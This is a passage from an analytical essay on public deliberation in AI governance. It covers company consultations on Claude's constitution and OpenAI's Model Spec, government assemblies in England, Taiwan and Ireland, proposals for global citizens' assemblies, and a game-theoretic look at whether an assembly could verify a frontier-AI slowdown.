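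Sometimes participants did bring up larger questions, but the process had no way to address them. One participant raised the question of who should have access to a powerful technology by proposing to keep AI away from people with criminal records, and the moderators removed the proposal. Another wrote that AI should be "humanity's helpers" and an assistant to all human beings. In the constitution, this hope about AI's place in the world became an instruction to choose whichever of two responses "most acts as humanity's helpers".

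The Collective Intelligence Project can rightly reply that how chatbots behave will shape society, because so many people use them to work and communicate. A public that wanted impartial chatbots in 2050 would have part of a vision of the future. But people can't settle the rest of that vision, such as who owns the chatbots and what income people live on, by training chatbots.

### Why developers keep the final say

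In all these projects, the developer or its research partners decided which statements counted, how to word them, and how to handle conflicts. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, argues more broadly that Anthropic's 2026 constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that its thoroughness makes matters that should stay open to public debate seem settled. However, a detailed public document also gives critics something specific to attack, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that it lets people tell whether a behaviour they dislike is an accident or a choice. The public can give feedback on the Model Spec but has no vote. The same account says that anyone at OpenAI may propose a change and that staff from many departments approve it.

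Developers give several reasons for not always doing what participants ask. Some requests, such as the one for a model that reports crimes, can't be carried out through training. Others depend on abilities the model may lack, such as working out a user's intentions. OpenAI also says that participants judged one conversation at a time and couldn't see the effects of millions of them. This last reason is the strongest. A person may see nothing wrong with a leaflet written for young mothers in one town, but still object to a machine that writes a different leaflet for every voter in the country. A developer that simply followed participants' rankings would give people something they had never considered. OpenAI also has its own interests. One stated goal of its Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate", which may not matter much to the people it consults.

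The argument about scale shows that somebody should review the rankings before they become rules, but not that the company has to do it alone. OpenAI could explain the danger of mass targeting to the participants and ask them again, as a deliberative poll would. It could also show them the final wording. It admits it did not do this, so nobody knows whether they would recognise the new rules as what they meant. The participants would not have been hard to find, since 685 of them came back for the later study of criteria.

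## Whether governments and companies should follow the results, and whether they do

If OpenAI had shown participants its new wording and they had objected, it would still have had to decide whether to give way. People who think it should usually rely on an argument with three steps:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. A well-run mini-public shows what those people would think if they were informed.
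3. Decision-makers should therefore give weight to what a mini-public concludes.

### Who should have a say

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin applies the first step to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The objection is fair, because how much harm to accept for a given benefit isn't a technical question, and most of the people who would suffer the harm don't work at OpenAI.

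Not everyone affected by AI can influence it by electing governments that can regulate it or by cancelling a subscription. A translator in Nairobi who loses her work to a model built in California has no vote in the United States and may never have been a customer. The first step supports giving her a say, but it doesn't establish how large a say, or that she should get it through a mini-public, because an ordinary poll would also count her opinion. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Anyone who wants decision-makers to listen to a mini-public of a few hundred people instead of polls has to defend the second step.

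### Whether laypeople can judge technical risk

Critics doubt that a weekend of briefings can prepare people to judge a technology that its own inventors disagree about. Some evidence supports them. In the glasses forum, only 13% of participants knew what kind of data frontier models use, even after deliberating.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an assembly is well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, and to reviewing whether institutions behaved acceptably. An assembly is badly suited to working out why an AI system malfunctioned, because that takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. There is also no time to convene an assembly during an emergency, but one that met earlier could have set limits on what officials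 may do.

Values and facts are harder to separate than this suggests, because the risk people should accept depends partly on how large the risk is, and experts disagree about that. An assembly can avoid some of the disagreement by making its answer conditional on the size of the risk. Suppose it concludes that no company should release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An engineer who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another who puts it at 1 in 20 would both reject the model. If a third engineer puts it at 1 in a million, the assembly can't settle the matter, but a minister couldn't either, because ministers also depend on advisers.

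### Whether everyone else should defer

The philosopher Cristina Lafont attacks the third step. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she grants that members of a mini-public may reach better conclusions than other people. But they do so by hearing arguments that the rest of the public hasn't heard, so their conclusions may differ from what the public thinks. If a government acts on those conclusions, it asks everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose.

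Following the results of a deliberation can demand a lot from people who did not take part. Among the South Koreans who deliberated, support for nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. If nobody switched in the other direction, about 64% of the initial supporters still wanted the weapons at the end. A South Korean who wants them therefore has no particular reason to think that deliberating would have changed her mind.

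Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, is the best-known defender of lotteries. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections favour people with money, connections and confidence, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance of taking part. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, adds in the podcast episode *Citizens Assemblies* that members chosen by lot don't have to think about the next election or raise campaign money. These are good reasons to trust an assembly's motives, but they don't resolve Lafont's objection, because a fair draw gives people who weren't drawn no reason to believe the conclusion is right. In a global assembly of 1,000 people, each person's chance of a seat would also be only about one in eight million.

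A better answer is to read "weight" in the third step as requiring only that a decision-maker consider the recommendations and explain in public which ones it accepts and why. Lafont objects to giving mini-publics the power to decide, but not to letting them inform public debate or challenge a decision. Nobody would have to defer to the assembly, since voters could read its reasons and the decision-maker's reply and side with either.

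### Consultation as publicity

If the results bind nobody, though, a company or government can take credit for listening and then do what it had planned. Petit and Oleart made this charge against the Belgian panel. The risk also exists outside AI. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam examine online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. They warn that such platforms can attract plenty of engagement without giving people real influence if no institution commits to using their input.

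The members of a mini-public are also badly placed to complain if their recommendations are ignored, because the group disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for its emphasis on lotteries and deliberation, and recommends studying lasting publics instead. A trade union, for example, can keep asking a minister about a broken promise for years, whereas 40 strangers who met over two weekends probably won't.

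In *Civic Wave*, Audrey Tang (2026) calls for an "engagement contract" that sets out in advance whom people's input will affect, and how. Tang also wants governments to say in advance what they won't do. For example, a government might promise never to censor everything online, even if a popular vote demanded it. Such a contract makes it easier to notice when a government ignores people's input, and it keeps people from deliberating about options that were never on offer.

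Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that without public input, a small group of people makes the rules for AI behind closed doors. Her lab organises forums for the companies, so she isn't a neutral judge, but even a self-serving consultation can constrain the firm that pays for it. After the forum Meta paid for on glasses, 72.7% of participants opposed glasses that always observe and decide alone what to record. If Meta ever sells such glasses, its critics can cite that figure. Consultations can constrain a company in this way only if it lets the researchers publish everything, including results it dislikes.

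### What companies have changed

A change counts as documented if records show what the decision-maker intended before the consultation, what the public asked for, and what the decision-maker then did differently. Often the only record is a statement that the public supports a policy the company or ministry already had. Such a statement can still be useful, for instance to get a bill through parliament, but it isn't evidence that the public changed anything.

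There seems to be no public record of any of the Industry-Wide Forum's six sponsors changing a product because of it. Even if a sponsor's product matched what participants wanted, that wouldn't show that the forum was the reason. For example, participants wanted AI agents to get the user's approval before completing risky tasks, but OpenAI's agent Operator already prompted users to approve important steps in January 2025, ten months before the forum. A sponsor that added such a step in 2026 might have been responding to the forum, copying a competitor or trying to avoid lawsuits.

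The best-documented changes by AI companies are small. Anthropic added one principle on disability rights to Claude's constitution, and OpenAI clarified some of its Model Spec. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore says the companies have followed through poorly. She advised OpenAI's 2023 programme, which chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to try out ways of gathering public input, and says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. She praises Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution but says the company has lacked the will to build on it, and asks it to open the constitution's next revision to the public. She considers Meta's forums one-off pilots, though the first gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries.

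Her complaint is mostly about scale. Companies might answer that consulting a billion users would not make the answers more representative or precise, but that would not explain why they so rarely report what they did with the answers they already have.

### What governments have done

The clearest claim that public input changed a government's rules on AI comes from English schools. In 2025, the Department for Education commissioned a consultation on generative AI in education, and teachers used prepared materials to hold discussions in their classrooms. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI, reports in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than 1,000 pupils took part over six weeks. He says they stressed that AI should not weaken their relationships with their teachers, and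 that the government changed its standards for generative AI in schools. Connected by Data lists the consultation among its projects, so a comparison of the standards before and after would be stronger evidence than his word. The consultation covered present uses of AI, and the department that commissioned it also wrote the standards.

Taiwan's assembly on online fraud is more famous, but its evidence is harder to interpret. It also dealt with a present problem. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Tang says Taiwan chose to ask about the fraud people were already facing rather than the risk of extinction. A ministry official quoted in archive.tw's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024) dates the assembly to 23 March. Participants sat at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine. An AI model then combined the tables'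 proposals into a package. Tang says 85% of the assembly agreed with the package and the other 15% could live with it. Tang also says that parties across the legislature then supported it, and that advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year.

Tang told archive.tw (2025) that most participants wanted, for example, political advertisements to carry a digital signature, platforms to check advertisers' identities, and platforms to pay for losses from unsigned advertisements, such as a $4 million scam. Tang has also said that Taiwan and Facebook agreed in 2019 on identity checks for political advertisers, and has described checks on all advertisers as an extension of that policy. So on identity checks, the assembly was at least partly endorsing something the government already favoured. It may have contributed more on making platforms pay for scams. The 94% fall is evidence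 that the rules worked, if nothing else explains it, but it isn't evidence of where they came from.

Ireland is known for its citizens' assemblies, two of which helped lead to referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that the Irish parliament's committee on AI recommended one on AI, among 85 recommendations in its first interim report, in December 2025. The committee repeated the recommendation in its second interim report, in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that earlier assemblies had created "real momentum for action" and that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs.

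The government has set up other bodies instead. The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported in October that the prime minister would lead a committee of ministers on AI, and the same newspaper's *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reported that he had announced a forum on AI's effects at work. Meanwhile, the parliamentary committee was finishing its third interim report, and Brennan's *Oireachtas committee members 'sought to water down report on artificial intelligence'* (2026) reported a complaint that some members had tried to weaken it. The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reported that Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly on 3 November, this time on technology's trade-offs. His party is in government, so the obstacle isn't simply that the proposal comes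 from the opposition.

The Irish proposals have also been vague about what the assembly would decide. The first was for an assembly on AI policy and ethics. The second was for one on AI, digitalisation and technology, which would consider how the country should deal with the transformation. That question is broad enough to produce a vision of Ireland's future, but its breadth also lets a minister postpone it, because no particular decision depends on the answer.

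France consulted more than 10,000 people online before it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. There is no clear record of governments making a commitment because of the consultation. About 60 countries signed a closing statement in favour of AI that is open, inclusive and trustworthy. This is consistent with what the public had said, but it would have been consistent with almost any other result too. The summit did lead to plans for more consultation. Davies notes that the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI, which began at the summit, is preparing deliberative polls in over 100 countries.

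### Plans for a global public

National consultations can't give a translator in Nairobi a say in decisions made in Washington or San Francisco, so several groups want to consult people across borders. The idea predates the present concern about AI. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, published in *Science* in 2020, proposed a worldwide assembly of laypeople on another technology whose effects cross borders. In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang suggested a global assembly on AI alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Democracy Without Borders describes a bolder idea from Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas, who would give a citizens' assembly real power over one company by adding it to OpenAI's board or putting it in place of the board's appointed members.

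Connected by Data worked out five templates for consulting the world on AI, which Davies (2024), in *OpenGovHub discussion*, summarises.

| Template | Who deliberates | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels that meet before a summit or scientific report | To the summit or the report's authors, through public delegates |
| Global assembly | An international assembly chosen by lottery, plus assemblies that communities organise themselves | Into reports and a "cultural wave" meant to influence policy and how people talk about AI |
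| Distributed dialogue | Local groups that follow a common plan | Into a global report, and to local decision-makers |
| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people on digital platforms | To industry and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | Existing assemblies, which an expert group pays to discuss AI | Through the existing assemblies, such as a standing climate assembly that takes up AI's energy use |

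The templates differ most in how they find an audience. A deliberative review has one from the start because it is tied to a summit with a set date and agenda, but it can discuss only what is on that agenda. A global assembly can set its own agenda but must then find an audience for its report. The assembly is the better choice for developing a vision of a future society, while the review is probably better for changing next year's rules.

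The Citizens' Track, a campaign for which Connected by Data acts as temporary secretariat, tries to combine the two. It developed around the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026. Its white paper, summarised in Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks the leaders of such meetings for "docking points", fixed places in the proceedings where officials hear and respond to the conclusions of public deliberations. It also asks funders to pay for community assemblies and the institutions that would connect them, and practitioners to produce good briefing materials. For the July meeting, the campaign had asked for an exhibition of existing public deliberations, speaking slots for people who had taken part in them, and video links through which citizens could question experts. In the longer run, it wants a permanent mechanism for tracking how public input has affected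 the discussions and reporting back to the participants.

The campaign points to a global assembly linked to the 2025 UN climate conference, where 100 people chosen by lottery spent more than 40 hours learning and made recommendations. This shows that a global assembly is feasible, as organisers had to show for citizens' assemblies long ago, but it is still unclear whether governments will respond. On 31 July, Citizens' Track on AI published recommendations for supporting a citizens' track at the next Dialogue, which suggests that the first had not created one. By September it was designing a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

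Landemore thinks there may be no time to build all this first. Her plan has three tiers. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would draft a statement most people could accept. Next, people would discuss and correct the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the UN, that could replace the earlier texts. The question about what people want concerns personal hopes and the others are mostly about rules, so even an exercise this large might not produce a vision of society.

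She admits that the first tier would be unrepresentative and that the models aren't neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found many models' values are more extreme than the average person's in any of the 88 countries compared, and that the models understate how much people's morals differ. The later tiers are meant to correct these problems. But an early draft with hundreds of millions of contributors might have so much authority that an assembly of a few hundred people would struggle to challenge it.

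Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the final text would not be enforceable in court, but governments and campaigners could invoke it. Landemore adds that states and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, chips and computing power. That would give them a reason to cooperate, but the governments and companies that control chips would first have to agree to withhold them.

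### Could an assembly be the witness?

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI and promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the companies still can't simply slow down, because each fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare this to a "stag hunt", a situation game theorists take from Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes.

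The payoffs in this table are invented. Each number is what one country gets.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 3 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down if *p* is above 75%. It needs only enough confidence in its rival, and nobody has to force it. Landemore and Tang conclude that a slowdown requires verification and a witness all sides find credible. They doubt that evaluators can be that witness if the AI companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. They propose a global citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments.

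Their argument depends on the payoff for racing while the rival slows down. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if all goes well and 0 if racing ends in catastrophe, which has probability *q*. Racing against a slower rival is then worth 6(1 − *q*), which is less than the 4 from a shared slowdown only if *q* is above one-third. A government that thinks catastrophe is less likely than that will race even if it is certain its rival has slowed down. It is no longer in a stag hunt, so a witness can't help. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, but the two governments would have to believe it too, and the Trump administration has rejected calls to slow down.

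If they do believe it, an assembly's lack of power is less of a problem than it first appears. A witness only needs to report believably, and to everyone at once, whether each side is keeping its word, which doesn't require the power to punish anyone. An assembly would be more believable if it were independent of the companies and governments.

But ordinary people can't tell from a visit to a data centre whether a company is training a more powerful model. As witnesses, they would have to rely on evaluators, and their testimony would be only as reliable as the evaluators' evidence. An assembly also can't force anyone to admit the evaluators. The companies have promised access voluntarily and could withdraw it, and China would have to admit inspectors whom the US government trusts. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the race could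 be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The US and Soviet governments used their own satellites to verify most of those treaties, and didn't agree to on-site inspections of each other's missiles until 1987. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what a data centre is training, so a slowdown would depend on inspections from the start.

Each government would also have to trust the members. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would include about 17 people from China and 4 from the United States. American officials might doubt that the Chinese members were free to speak, and Chinese officials might distrust an assembly designed by academics at Yale and Oxford. Organisers would probably need the Chinese government's permission to hold the lottery in China, which would limit the assembly's independence.

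An assembly without powers could more plausibly act as a jury, which hears evidence that others have the authority to collect. If governments agreed on inspections, it could choose the risk thresholds, a judgement about values that Landemore and Tang rightly don't want to leave to the companies. It could also question the evaluators in public and say whether it found them convincing. But getting governments to agree to inspections is the hardest part. Until they do, an assembly might achieve more by influencing a government's goals than by monitoring its actions. If Americans who already tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast began to choose candidates on that basis, racing to develop it would become less attractive to an American president. China's leaders would face much less pressure from voters.

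### What makes public input usable

The English schools consultation had several advantages over most of the others. The first was that the government could still change its standards, so the pupils' views arrived in time to influence them. The Irish committee could improve its chances of getting an assembly by tying it to a decision the government must make by a certain date, such as who will pay to retrain people whose jobs AI takes over.

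Public input also needs to be addressed to a named body with the power to act on it. The Department for Education could change its own standards. The Industry-Wide Forum had six sponsors, so each could easily leave the response to the others, and a global constitution for AI would be addressed to everybody. Organisers can reduce this problem by naming who is responsible for responding to each question, such as a company for questions about its product or a ministry for questions about its law.

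Participants should also know the downsides of each option. If people say only that AI should be safe, they haven't told Altman which downsides they would accept. Organisers could ask instead whether a company should delay a model by six months for more safety tests if that would also delay a promising drug by six months. People would disagree, but a majority either way would favour a particular decision. Experts would have to estimate the delay honestly, and organisers should note any disagreement among them in the briefing.

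A government or company that receives recommendations from the public should promise to reply publicly to each one by a fixed date, with reasons for any it rejects. It can keep this promise even when it disagrees. A promise to adopt whatever people recommend is worse because politicians tend to break it. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others, and many members felt betrayed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale, the "Democracy Levels", for judging how democratic an AI organisation's decisions are. Outsiders could use published replies as evidence for such a rating.

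A decision-maker can make its reply much more credible by publishing its own plan before the consultation starts. If Taiwan's ministry had published draft rules for online advertising before 23 March 2024, anyone could now compare the draft with the assembly's proposals and the final law to see which parts the 447 participants changed.
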